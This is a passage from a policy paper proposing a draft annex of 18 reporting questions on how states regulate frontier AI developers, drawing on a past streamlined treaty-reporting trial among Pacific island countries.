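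A shared form for several treaties could save more time, but it is hard to add later. Australia's environment department (DEWHA) tried one template for five biodiversity treaties in eight Pacific island countries. *Streamlined reporting by Pacific Island countries to the biodiversity-related multilateral environmental agreements* (DEWHA, 2009) reports that the countries in the second year's trial expected to save staff time and money. Two treaty secretariats welcomed the template, two would not fully support it because they had just changed their own reporting systems, and one did not reply. The treaties also had different reporting cycles, and the template could not become official without each treaty's approval. An AI treaty could avoid some of these problems by letting states reuse answers they have given elsewhere, as long as they copy them into its form.

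### A draft annex

These 18 questions cover all the required elements. At the rates assumed above, a state with a full set of rules would need about 132 hours over five years to answer them. The usual four answers are the information, "none", "does not arise" or "withheld", and a few questions also allow "in part" or "not known". A state that answers "none" to question 3 would otherwise complete only questions 1, 2, 9 and 10, and software would fill in the rest.

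1. Which office should other governments contact about frontier models?
2. Which developers headquartered in your territory, if any, have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP?
3. Which laws, agreements and guidelines apply to frontier developers, and when did each start, become punishable or end?
4. What decides whether they cover a model or developer: compute, revenue, capability, description, service type, designation or agreement?
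5. If there is a compute threshold, what is it, is it a definition or a presumption, and which compute counts?
6. Which models are exempt: military, research, open-weight or other?
7. Do the rules apply to models that developers use only in-house: yes, no or in part?
8. How many developers and released models did the rules cover on 1 January?
9. Which public body, if any, can compel a developer to give information, and what is the maximum penalty for refusing?
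10. Which public body, if any, can delay, restrict or switch off a model, and under which law?
11. When, if ever, did a public body last penalise a frontier developer or restrict a model, and under which law?
12. Which of the listed events, if any, must developers include in a risk assessment?
13. Who, if anyone, sets the unacceptable level of risk, and who reviews the assessment?
14. Who, if anyone, tests models before release, and is the basis law, agreement or the developer's choice?
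15. Before which event must tests take place, for at least how many days and with what access?
16. What limits, if any, do your rules place on foreign public testers' access to models?
17. How soon, if at all, must developers report a serious incident, counting from when and to whom?
18. Must developers protect model weights against theft and, if so, which published standard applies?

Questions 3, 10 and 14 matter most, because without them State A's voluntary agreements and State B's statute would look alike again. A reasonable drafter could decide several of the others differently.

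Question 8 could move to the supplement if many states have no register of developers. Question 16 is useful mainly because of the United States, and a drafter might drop it if that made American participation more likely. The figure in question 2 is there for convenience and sets no rule, but more companies will exceed it over time. The United Kingdom would already need to add a note, because Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.

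The parties could make the whistleblower question compulsory if they expect to negotiate limits on AI development later, since employees would then have violations to report. Drafters who think public pressure matters more than comparison might restore the statement of why a policy is adequate, accepting that most answers will be promotional.

Bills and draft policies, which are optional, may be the hardest element to classify. In South Africa's case, this entry was more informative than any of the required ones. Requiring it would give many states without rules something useful to report, but it would also encourage promises that readers could mistake for policies. A drafter who wanted to require it could limit the answer to the title of a published draft, the body considering it and the date of the next formal step.
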